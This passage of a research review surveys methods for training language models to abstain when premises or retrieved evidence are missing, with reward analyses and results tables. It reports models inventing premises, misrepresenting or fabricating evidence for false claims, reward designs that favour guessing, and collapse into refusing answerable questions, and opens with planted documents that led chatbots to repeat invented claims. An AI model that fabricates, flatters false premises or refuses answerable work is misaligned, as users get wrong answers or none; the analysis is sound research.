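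Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers had to supply these documents as local files, which a system might reasonably give more weight than a web page.

The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that a journalist published a blog post with the invented claim of being the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots repeated it as fact within 24 hours. According to 24 Канал's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, Google later changed its spam rules to forbid such manipulation, but researchers could still get its system to accept other invented facts.

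By contrast, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked about them. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Other pages had probably already refuted many of these stories directly, as the added true reports do in *DRNoise*.

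No such pages contradicted the hot-dog claim, and neither did any records. A good response would have attributed the claim to the journalist's own blog and added that nothing else supported it. *DRNoise* doesn't test for this kind of response, because the records always contain the right answer and the grader accepts only that answer. If an agent noticed the conflict over Orison, failed to resolve it and explained why, it would still score zero, even though it avoided the planted answer.

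## Training models to stop when a problem lacks a premise

Word problems with a missing premise are easier to study than search tasks, because everything the model has to examine is in the question. When a search agent gathers evidence from many documents, it is often hard to tell whether it overlooked a problem or noticed it and carried on. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often notice that something is missing and answer anyway. Its method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. Two models trained this way almost always abstained once they had noticed a gap, but one of them still overlooked the gap in 27% of cases, and both refused some solvable problems.

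### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Gu and colleagues tested such models on questions with insufficient information. They used a second model to judge whether the working identified that something was missing, and also checked whether the tested model abstained in its final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the problem in 45% of cases but abstained in only 19%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified it in 53% and abstained in 21%. The researchers call this difference the *detection-to-abstention gap*.

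*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a response usually develops. The model writes something like "we need to know" in the first half of its working, then writes "let us assume" and builds a long calculation on a number it has made up.

### A judgement before the solution

Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to begin its working with a short judgement. The model lists what the question gives and what it asks for, checks whether the given information is enough, and concludes either ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it concludes UNANSWERABLE, it must end its working there, and it then explains what is missing. Otherwise it goes on to solve the problem.

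In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model points out that the total number of slices is missing, and stops. The answer depends on that total, since a pizza of 12 slices would leave three and a pizza of 24 would leave eight.

The check in these examples tests whether the necessary quantities are present, not whether they are credible. The Merrowby survey with the impossible margin of error would probably pass, because it gives a figure for piped water. The method therefore trains models to abstain, but teaches them only a small part of source criticism.

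GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows, so Gu and colleagues started with supervised fine-tuning on 1,091 examples. GPT-5.2 wrote these examples after being told whether each question was answerable. Fine-tuning alone made the models too cautious. DeepSeek answered 89% of solvable problems and Qwen only 77%. Reinforcement learning later raised both rates to about 95%.

### What the reward favours on a hard problem

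The reward for the reinforcement learning stage has four parts. A response earns 1 point for the correct format and 1 point if it does what its own conclusion implies, so a model that declares a question unanswerable and then answers it loses a point. A response that meets both conditions also receives a task reward:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient information | none exists | 0 (any answer) | 1 |
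| Well-defined | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The fourth part applies only when the model fails, and adds or subtracts up to 0.1 points based on the length of the response. When the model answers a question that lacks information, a shorter response scores higher, which discourages long calculations from invented premises. When it fails on a solvable problem, a longer response scores higher, which encourages a fuller attempt.

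Suppose a model correctly classifies a hard problem as solvable and has probability p of answering it correctly. Ignoring length, the task reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The expected reward for answering is therefore p, which is p + 1 higher than for abstaining, so guessing is better even when p = 0.

GRPO would reinforce such guesses. If three of four responses to a solvable problem are wrong and the fourth abstains, their total scores are 2, 2, 2 and 1. The advantages are +0.58 for each wrong answer and −1.73 for the abstention, so training makes the wrong answers more likely. The *TruthRL* reward, which gives −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, would make the wrong answers less likely and the abstention more likely.

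This choice makes sense if the aim is to teach a model to recognise whether a question determines an answer, because a problem can be answerable even when the model is too weak to solve it. But the user still receives a wrong answer in that case, and a developer would need another method to train the model to indicate when it can't solve a problem.

In practice, the model may be unsure whether a premise is missing. Let q be the probability that one is. Abstaining then has an expected task reward of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and answering has (1 − q)p. Abstaining is better when

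q > (1 + p)/(2 + p).

The threshold is 67% for a problem the model would certainly solve if it were complete, and 50% for a problem it would certainly get wrong. Harder problems therefore have a lower threshold, but the model should still answer them unless it estimates that a premise is more likely missing than not.

### Results and false refusals

The table compares Judge-Then-Solve with two other methods. One instructs the model to check for missing information, and the other is plain GRPO, which used the task reward but not the special format.

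| Method | DeepSeek: noticed / abstained | Qwen: noticed / abstained | DeepSeek: solvable problems refused | Qwen: solvable problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% / 18.6% | 52.9% / 21.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 56.5% / 52.7% | 72.8% / 65.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 64.7% / 52.7% | 69.4% / 63.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% / 88.5% | 72.9% / 72.4% | 7.6% | 5.3% |

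Judge-Then-Solve almost closed the gap between noticing a missing premise and abstaining, partly because of its format. A model that writes UNANSWERABLE has to stop, so it has little opportunity to notice a missing premise and still answer. Noticing it is harder, and Qwen was no better at this with Judge-Then-Solve than with a simple instruction.

The format helped DeepSeek much more than Qwen. Gu and colleagues also trained both models with fine-tuning and the length reward but without the format. DeepSeek then abstained on 61.1% of the questions with insufficient information, compared with 88.5% with Judge-Then-Solve. Qwen abstained on 69.2%, only three percentage points less than with the format, and refused 1.6% of solvable problems. For Qwen, the format therefore increased abstention slightly and false refusals by a similar amount. The researchers trained each version only once, so a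 difference of three points could be due to chance.

Gu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on solvable problems as mild: it fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. These figures appear to count only the problems the model attempted, because one version of Qwen has an accuracy of 89% despite answering only 77% of the problems. If so, the share of all solvable problems answered correctly fell from about 92% to 80% for DeepSeek and from about 98% to 88% for Qwen. That is a substantial loss for a maths tutor, but it may be acceptable where a wrong answer does serious harm.

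Training on missing premises doesn't have to reduce performance on solvable problems this much. Plain GRPO led to almost no false refusals, and on a separate set of hard competition problems it slightly raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right. Qwen's responses to those problems also became about a fifth shorter, with less repetitive self-doubt. The extra decline under Judge-Then-Solve may come from the fine-tuning examples, which made the models cautious, or from the much shorter reasoning. Responses to solvable problems were half as long as before for DeepSeek and less than a third as long for Qwen.

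### Naming the missing premise

An abstention is more useful if it correctly identifies what is missing. *Abstain-R1* gives the example of a problem where x is positive, cos(arctan(x)) = x, and the task is to find x² + y. Nothing defines y, so a model that declines to answer but requests more information about x has misread the problem.

On unanswerable questions, *Abstain-R1* gives 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small verifier model accepts the explanation of what is missing. On answerable questions, it uses the same task reward as Judge-Then-Solve. Its reinforcement learning stage reuses the altered maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% unanswerable.

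After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and explained the problem correctly in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Most of the ability to explain came from fine-tuning on examples. Without that stage, the model still refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave a correct explanation for only 8.5%. Removing the reward for explanations lowered correct explanations only to 50.2%.

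The false refusal rate rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions increased from 48.8% to 57.2%. *Abstain-R1* concludes that the training preserves performance. But when the researchers left the unanswerable questions out of the training, accuracy rose to 67.5%, about ten points higher than when the model learned to abstain, and false refusals fell to 0.5%. The model trained without those questions rarely refused unanswerable ones.

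The penalty for refusing answerable questions matters a great deal, because without it the model refused 36.2% of them, along with 82.4% of unanswerable ones. A larger model can achieve much of the same result without this training. With five worked examples in its prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 66.2% of unanswerable questions and correctly explained 60.1%, with fewer false refusals than the trained model.

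### Asking for the premise and then solving the problem

Qiu and colleagues go further with a method called GRIL, which trains the model to report that a premise is missing and then use the premise once it is supplied. They delete a sentence containing a number from a maths problem. If the model reports that information is missing, a program supplies the deleted sentence and the model can solve the completed problem. If the model tries to solve the incomplete version, the program returns a message that the attempt failed.

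The model earns 0.3 points for detecting the gap at once, 0.15 after one failed attempt and 0.075 after two, where the basic reward is 1. It earns another 0.7 for solving the completed problem. It loses 2 points if it requests information when the problem is already complete, so that it doesn't learn to always ask.

Under this scoring, the model does better to try the problem before asking for a missing premise. If the problem is incomplete and the model asks only after its attempt fails, it loses just 0.15 points. It should therefore ask first only if 0.15q > 2(1 − q), which means it must be more than about 93% sure that a premise is missing. This assumes that an early failure doesn't affect its later work. Outside training, the user may not know that the attempt failed, and would be left with an invented answer.

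The table shows how often each model detected the missing premise in altered school maths questions and how often it went on to solve the problem.

| Model | Original: detected / solved | Fine-tuning: detected / solved | GRIL: detected / solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% / 1.8% | 64.6% / 31.6% | 90.8% / 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% / 20.6% | 90.3% / 62.7% | 88.0% / 73.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% / 16.0% | 82.4% / 48.4% | 84.6% / 52.3% |
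| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% / 41.3% | 92.8% / 63.6% | 96.5% / 72.8% |

Three of the four models detected missing premises about as often with GRIL as with fine-tuning, and GRIL's main advantage was that they were better at solving the problem afterwards. GRIL also produced few false alarms. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, Qiu and colleagues' reported precision and recall imply that the two Qwen2.5 models asked for unnecessary information on about 3.5% and 1.7% of the complete problems.

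Both models also improved at ordinary maths, with the smaller one rising from 52.0% to 69.7% on standard school problems. The researchers attribute this to more careful reading, but half of the training problems were complete, so ordinary practice could explain much of the gain.

### Using failed attempts as a signal

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, address a model's ignorance instead of missing premises. All their training questions have answers, but many are beyond what the model knows. They start from the *TruthRL* reward and then adjust the advantage of each response that declines by adding

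1 − 2p̂,

where p̂ is the share of the model's attempts at that question that were correct. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong and two refusals. Ordinary GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of +0.71. Since p̂ is 1/6, the adjustment adds 0.67, for a total of +1.37. If five answers had been right and one wrong, the advantage of a refusal would have been −1.37. Changing only the advantage of refusals leaves the signal for right and wrong answers intact.

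TIAR's gains over the plain *TruthRL* reward were small. It had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same average accuracy. On maths problems with missing information, its abstention score fell from 78.9 to 77.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 92.9 to 94.0 for Qwen3-8B. Pan and colleagues claim the best results in five of six categories, but their table doesn't support this for either model. TIAR also couldn't distinguish a missing premise from a very hard problem, because every attempt would count as wrong in both cases.

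### Whether the signal exists before training

Training models to stop would be easier if they already detected that a question has no answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for a signal of this in 11 models, using requests that break a formal rule. One request was for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, but models sometimes answer 0.

A single direction in a model's activations separated impossible requests from answerable ones before the model began its response, with an average score of 0.94 (0.5 is chance). Pushing the activations along this direction also changed how often some models acknowledged that a request was impossible. In the clearest cases, the effect was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than that of a random push.

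Du and Hu also compared this direction with the one that governs safety refusals. The average cosine similarity was 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was also low in models before instruction training, so post-training didn't create the separation. This suggests that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests won't by itself teach it to reject impossible ones. But Du and Hu limit their main claims to formal impossibility, such as breaking a rule of arithmetic, which is different from lacking a fact.

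Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, come closer to missing evidence. Their questions include some with no known answer, some about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some that lack a necessary document. Just before the response begins, they compare the model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention:

Δ = score of the top answering token − score of the top abstaining token.

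The model leans towards answering if Δ is positive. The sign of Δ matched what the model eventually did in 97.6% of cases. Across ten models, Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers then identified the components of each model that most affected Δ, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Strengthening these later components reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised false refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%.

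Having a small separate network decide whether to answer, based on the activity of these components, worked better. The network was correct in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own leanings and about 69% for a similar network that used randomly chosen components. False refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, as the figures suggest, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. The signal therefore helped more to prevent unnecessary refusals than to catch missing information.

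Together, these results support the idea that models often fail to act on information they already have. Noticing is still an unsolved problem, since a score of 0.81 leaves many errors. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure captures common wordings of abstention and could miss others.

### Questions that assume something false

A question can also contain a false premise, which a good response corrects instead of asking for more information. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions from about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations.

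Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the claims were worded most forcefully, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Some of the improvement came from the models disagreeing more often in general. Reasoning raised the share of false claims that Qwen3 8B rejected from 54.7% to 67.2%, but lowered the share of true claims it accepted from 76.8% to 69.8%. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

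A gap similar to the one between detection and abstention appears when models support false claims. The researchers read 240 such responses from two open models and found that the reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In 43%, the models selected or misrepresented evidence to fit the claim. Around 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article. Training on questions with deleted premises might not fix this, because here the question looks complete and the user's wording favours agreement.

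### When declining is the wrong response

For many incomplete questions, searching again or asking the user a question would be more helpful than abstaining, as Liu and colleagues argue. But the models they tested often chose the wrong remedy and rarely recognised their own limits. GPT-4o identified only 20% of the cases in which it needed to reason for longer, and Llama-3-70B only 2%.

Liu and colleagues propose that the model should first write the follow-up question it needs answered. If that question has a factual answer, the model should search. If several answers would be reasonable, it should ask the user to choose. If the model has merely repeated the original question, it probably needs to reason for longer. To tell the first two cases apart, the researchers give the model an invented answer and ask for a different one. A model can easily replace "New York" with "London" when the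 question is which city the user meant, but it tends to repeat the invented answer when it lacks the fact. This procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing a remedy from 49% to 61%, so its choices are still unreliable.

The objection applies less to a model that names what is missing, because the user or a search tool can then supply it. GRIL trains this exchange, although its program always provides the missing sentence. Qiu and colleagues also tested models with users who replied "I don't know" or "Don't ask me". The smaller Qwen2.5 model's success rate in these conversations rose from 62.5% to 86.7% after training.

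A model can also give a conditional answer. If Jenny's pizza has N slices, then 5N/12 − 2 are left, and a user who knows N can work out the number. Judge-Then-Solve instructs the model that grades its training responses to count a formula with variables as an answer, so a response that gave only this formula would receive the same task reward as one that invented the number of slices. This could teach a model to withhold a useful partial result.

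### The marks of edited problems

Researchers usually make unanswerable questions by editing answerable ones, and the edits can leave traces. The pizza problem, for example, mentions two slices alongside fractions of a whole, which looks odd even before any calculation. A model could learn to refuse problems with such oddities without checking whether the remaining information is enough. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions may leave such traces and cover only a narrow range of missing information.

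Tests on other subjects only partly address this worry. GRIL also improved results on general knowledge and common-sense questions, but the researchers had removed premises from those in the same way. Judge-Then-Solve's tests included questions on history, science and medical diagnosis, although its training problems were mostly mathematical.

*Abstain-R1* offers a more useful comparison because it includes two tests built by others. Training raised refusals of unanswerable questions by 58.7 percentage points on the paper's own test, but by only 10.1 and 9.1 points on the other two. On one of those, the original model already refused 82.3%, which left little room for improvement. On the other, the trained model still refused only 40.1%, so a lot of what it had learned didn't carry over.

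A more direct check would remove a sentence that the solution doesn't need. The problem would then show signs of editing but remain solvable, so a model that had learned to look for a missing premise would still answer it.

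## Training models to decline when retrieved documents lack the answer

A model that answers from retrieved documents has to compare the question with pages of text, whereas a maths problem with a missing premise can be checked on its own. Most of those pages are on the right topic whether or not they contain the answer. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make this comparison by showing them questions with and without the supporting passages. After training, one model declined 75% of unanswerable questions about research papers, up from 42%. However, its overall accuracy rose by only two points, and the skill carried over poorly to a different set of questions.

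### A quote for every answer

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, DeepMind's early attempt to train a system to decline when retrieved documents lack the answer. The system sends a question to Google Search, and a language model writes up to 64 candidate answers, each with a passage from one of the results. A constraint on the model's output allows only exact quotes. A reward model trained on about 33,000 human comparisons then picks the best candidate.

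Menick and colleagues trained the language model itself always to answer, but the system showed "I don't know" instead if the best candidate answer scored below a threshold. Human raters found 80% of the answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported by the quote. When the system attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, the share rose to about 90%. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20. For questions that asked for an explanation, the share rose from 67% to 80%. These figures are rough because each test had only about 120 questions.

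An answer can be supported by a source and still be false. In *GopherCite* (2022), a summary for general readers, Menick and colleagues give the example of a user who asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. The system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It relied on whatever pages the search returned, and the researchers left the problem of unreliable sources for later work. Citations have since become common in search chatbots. GRACE has also trained the model itself to decline, instead of using a separate threshold, but it doesn't teach the model to judge whether its sources are reliable either.

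### A label for the documents, not the answer

GopherCite's raters judged finished answers, whereas *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. They are sufficient if they support a plausible answer, regardless of the answer key. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient, because the country must be France. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly in 93% of 115 difficult cases, without seeing the right answers.

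The researchers then used these labels to study several models, all now old. Retrieved text made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is reasonable, because the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models gave many wrong answers instead of declining.

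The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents. Some answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and for others the model filled the gap from memory. An outcome reward would reinforce all of these answers. This could happen often, because the documents supplied with MuSiQue, a standard test, were insufficient for 55% of the sampled questions.

A system that declined whenever the documents were insufficient would lose the answers that models get right anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore predicted which answers were wrong by combining the model's confidence with a label for whether the documents were sufficient. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in the best case and made no difference in another, when the same share of questions was answered. Fine-tuning models on examples of "I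 don't know" was less successful, as they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

Google has since used the idea in a system that searches repeatedly until it has sufficient context, which Google Research describes in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. If a project document gives only a server's ID, for example, the system can look up that ID in another database to find the server's specifications.

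The definition covers missing and contradictory evidence, but not false evidence. The five Merrowby pages that give 80% would count as sufficient, because they support a plausible answer. The survey with the impossible margin of error would probably count as sufficient too.

### Why random text teaches a shortcut

To train a model to recognise insufficient documents, a developer needs examples of them. An easy way to build the training set is to pair half of the questions with only their supporting passages and the other half with random irrelevant text. For the Merrowby question, the model might see either the census table or an article about volcanoes. It could classify either one correctly by checking whether the text mentions Merrowby. This shortcut would fail on the map, the council minute and the history of the waterworks, which are all on topic but don't give the number of households.

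In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) trained models to label passages "Sufficient" or "Insufficient" for answering a question. The insufficient passages were on a closely related topic. For example, they might pair a question about the 1905 theory of the photoelectric effect with a passage about the effect's discovery in 1887. This training made the models too cautious about answerable questions, and they needed a second stage of training to correct it.

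GRACE produces near misses automatically. Zhao and colleagues start with questions whose supporting passages people have already marked. They used 2,000 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia, and about 2,600 from QASPER, which asks about research papers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Five retrieval methods, ranging from one that always finds the evidence to random selection, each fetch five passages for every question.
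2. For each method, the researchers randomly split the questions into two halves.
3. In one half, they make sure that the supporting passages are present, replacing the lowest-ranked passages if necessary.
4. In the other half, they remove any supporting passages and put in distracting ones.

The number of passages stays the same, so the model can't use it as a clue. The researchers make a new split for each retrieval method, so a question can appear both with and without its evidence. If the splits are independent, 15 out of 16 questions should appear both ways.

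To test the construction, the researchers also trained a model on the easy pairing. It declined 60% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, compared with 66% for GRACE. The difference is only 13 questions, and they trained each version once, so it could be chance. The effect on quoting was clearer. The model's quotes scored 45 for how closely they matched the marked evidence, compared with 70 for GRACE, probably because a model that sees evidence only on its own never has to pick it out from other text.

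Another comparison gives weaker support to steps 3 and 4. Removing them slightly raised overall accuracy when the test used a familiar retrieval method (from 81.2% to 82.0%), but lowered it when the method was unfamiliar (from 83.6% to 80.6%). Editing the passages may therefore mainly help a model handle new kinds of search results.

### What GRACE rewards

The model must begin its response by either quoting evidence or stating that the evidence is insufficient. In the second case, it can still answer from memory if it labels the answer as such. A response in the wrong format receives no reward. The table shows the rewards for correctly formatted responses.

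| Documents | Quotes evidence and answers | Declares the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1.5, plus a bonus for accuracy | 0.5 |
| Insufficient | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The bonus depends on how closely the quote and the answer match the reference versions. Let s be the probability that the documents are sufficient, and c the average bonus the model would earn if they are. Quoting then has an expected reward of 0.5 + s(1 + c), and declaring the evidence insufficient has 0.5 + (1 − s). Quoting is better when

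s > 1/(2 + c).

With a bonus of 0.5, the threshold is 40%, so the reward leans slightly towards answering.

This reward makes the right choice depend on the documents rather than on what the model already knows, which avoids a problem with *TruthRL*. *TruthRL* gives full marks to an agent that remembers the 64% figure for Merrowby and implies that its documents show it. Under GRACE, that response earns 0.5 points, while one that says the documents are insufficient earns 1.5, and adding the remembered figure to the second response earns nothing more.

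### Results and transfer

The table shows the share of answerable questions each model got right, the share of unanswerable ones it declined, and its overall accuracy. The prompted models received three worked examples but no extra training. ARENA is another reinforcement learning method, whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence.

| Model | QASPER: right / declined / overall | HotpotQA: right / declined / overall |
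|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 78.8% / 42.2% / 72.5% | 89.5% / 60.8% / 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on GRACE's data | 62.3% / 67.3% / 63.1% | 84.1% / 44.1% / 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5% / 20.7% / 64.4% | 90.5% / 38.7% / 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% / 74.9% / 74.4% | 91.6% / 66.2% / 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 70.6% / 30.7% / 63.7% | 27.4% / 89.2% / 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% / 74.5% / 70.9% | 88.9% / 44.6% / 70.8% |

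On QASPER, GRACE's Qwen model correctly declined 82 more questions than the prompted model but answered 55 fewer correctly. The net gain of 27 is small because only 251 of the 1,451 questions were unanswerable. The same model would have a much larger advantage on a collection with a higher share of unanswerable questions.

After training with ARENA, the same Qwen model declined about half as many unanswerable questions on QASPER, and about a third fewer on HotpotQA, as it did when prompted. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports the same effect in mathematics, where training only on solvable problems nearly eliminated refusals.

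GRACE can make a model decline less often. The prompted Llama model declined to answer 89% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but got only 27% of the answerable ones right, so it was probably refusing far too often. GRACE more than tripled the model's correct answers but halved its correct refusals.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a model on HotpotQA after training it on a different dataset, and report that it still beat the prompted model. Their figures show this for only two of the four retrieval methods, where the trained model's overall accuracy was 78.0% against 77.8% for the prompted model, and 73.2% against 72.4%. With the other two, the prompted model scored more than a percentage point higher. The trained model also declined unanswerable questions about as often as the prompted one. Much of what models learn from GRACE may therefore be specific to the kind of question and document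 they were trained on.

### When declining is the easier reward

The Llama model refused too much before training, but a reward for declining can also cause excessive refusal, as Park, Cho and Lee (2026) explain in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. They train one model in two roles, a searcher that gathers documents and a generator that answers or declines. The generator earns 1 point for a correct answer when the documents are sufficient, or for declining when they are not.

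The generator earns a point for declining whenever the documents are insufficient, but it earns a point for answering only if the documents are sufficient and its answer is correct. Suppose the documents are sufficient with probability s, and the generator would then answer correctly with probability a. Answering has an expected reward of sa and declining has 1 − s, so answering is better when s > 1/(1 + a). If the generator always answers correctly from sufficient documents, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure that they are sufficient, but if it would be right only 30% of the time, this threshold rises to 77%. The generator therefore learns to decline when the evidence is hard to use, even if the documents probably contain it.

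This also harms the searcher, which earns a point only if its documents are sufficient and the generator doesn't decline. If the generator rejects difficult evidence, the searcher gets no reward for finding it.

The remedy is to train the generator on *hard-positive evidence*, which the researchers make by adding irrelevant or loosely related documents to ones that are sufficient to answer the question. The answer is still there, so the model gets no reward for declining. When random text appeared only in unanswerable examples, the model could treat it as a sign that the answer was missing. Including it in answerable examples removes that shortcut.

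Suppose training includes 20 cluttered sets of documents, 18 of which lack the answer. Declining every set earns 18 points, while answering every set earns at most 2. If 20 cluttered sets that contain the answer are added, declining every set still earns 18 points, but answering every set can earn up to 22. Park and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified model that accepts documents up to some level of difficulty.

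When the researchers left out the hard-positive examples, the generator declined more of the questions it should have answered. Its average accuracy across seven question sets fell from 47.2% to 44.6%, even though the researchers didn't allow it to decline in these tests. It had apparently declined too often during training and so had less practice at using messy evidence.

The added documents were irrelevant but not misleading or contradictory, so the method doesn't prepare a model for the conflict between the Merrowby census and the medical officer. The training also counted documents as sufficient if one of them contained the text of the correct answer. A page reporting that 64% of Merrowby's pipes were iron would pass this check.

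### A group in which every response declines

Once a model declines almost every question, GRPO may be unable to correct it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and declining 0. The model samples eight responses to a question that its documents clearly answer, and all eight decline. Every score is 0, so every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model still answers 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight will contain an answer, but if it answers 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% will.

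This is part of what happened in the experiments by Che and colleagues, where a model stopped answering easy questions within ten training steps. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and this should pull the model back. It was what mainly kept Chen's model answering under Binary RAR. But Che and colleagues prove that the pull can vanish along with the reward. If the model chooses to answer with probability p, training changes its inclination to answer, v, in proportion to

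p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the expected score of answering, v₀ the original inclination and β the strength of the penalty. At p = 50%, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.1%, it is about 0.001, and it shrinks the penalty as much as the reward.

A developer might not notice the collapse. The average score starts below zero because of the wrong answers, then rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve seems to show improvement.

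GRPO can also cancel the effect of the size of the penalty for wrong answers. If seven of eight responses decline and one answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. A penalty of 1, 3 or 9 gives the same numbers, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A model that rarely answers therefore learns to answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, even if the developer wanted 75%. Discarding groups with identical scores and sampling new ones doesn't solve either problem.

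The collapse isn't always permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model had almost stopped answering by step 10, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on many questions. This was a single run, and few developers would wait that long for a model to recover.

One condition of the proof is that answering everything scores worse on average than declining everything, and GRACE doesn't meet it. Half of its examples have sufficient documents, so a model that always declared them insufficient would average 1 point, while one that always quoted evidence would average 1 plus half the bonus. This may be why GRACE avoided a collapse. If every response in a group wrongly declined an answerable question, the model would still learn nothing from that group, because all the responses would score 0.5.

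Che and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model answers every question during training and reports its confidence. The reward must cover both correct answers and accurate confidence, because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could get a perfect score by always being wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With both parts, the share of questions their smaller model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They used short factual questions without documents, so nobody knows how well this works when confidence should depend on retrieved evidence.

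### A reward that depends on the question

Search agents can also learn to decline too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. When the model was not first fine-tuned on search examples, it learned to decline 99.9% of questions. GRPO's reward scaling may explain why such a small reward had this effect. If three of four responses are wrong and the fourth declines, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place.

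Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), sets a different reward for each question. The researchers first measure how often a version of the agent that never declines gets the question right. If that share is p, declining starts with a reward of

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 5%. With γ = 0.2, declining earns 0.13 points on a question the agent gets right half the time, and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. If the agent's chances haven't changed, it should decline when p is below about 25%. With γ = 1, it should decline below 50%. During training, the reward for declining falls if the agent declines more often than predicted and rises if it declines less often.

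The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which searched Wikipedia to answer questions that combine several facts. The table shows average results for models that had first learned to search from examples. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
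| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

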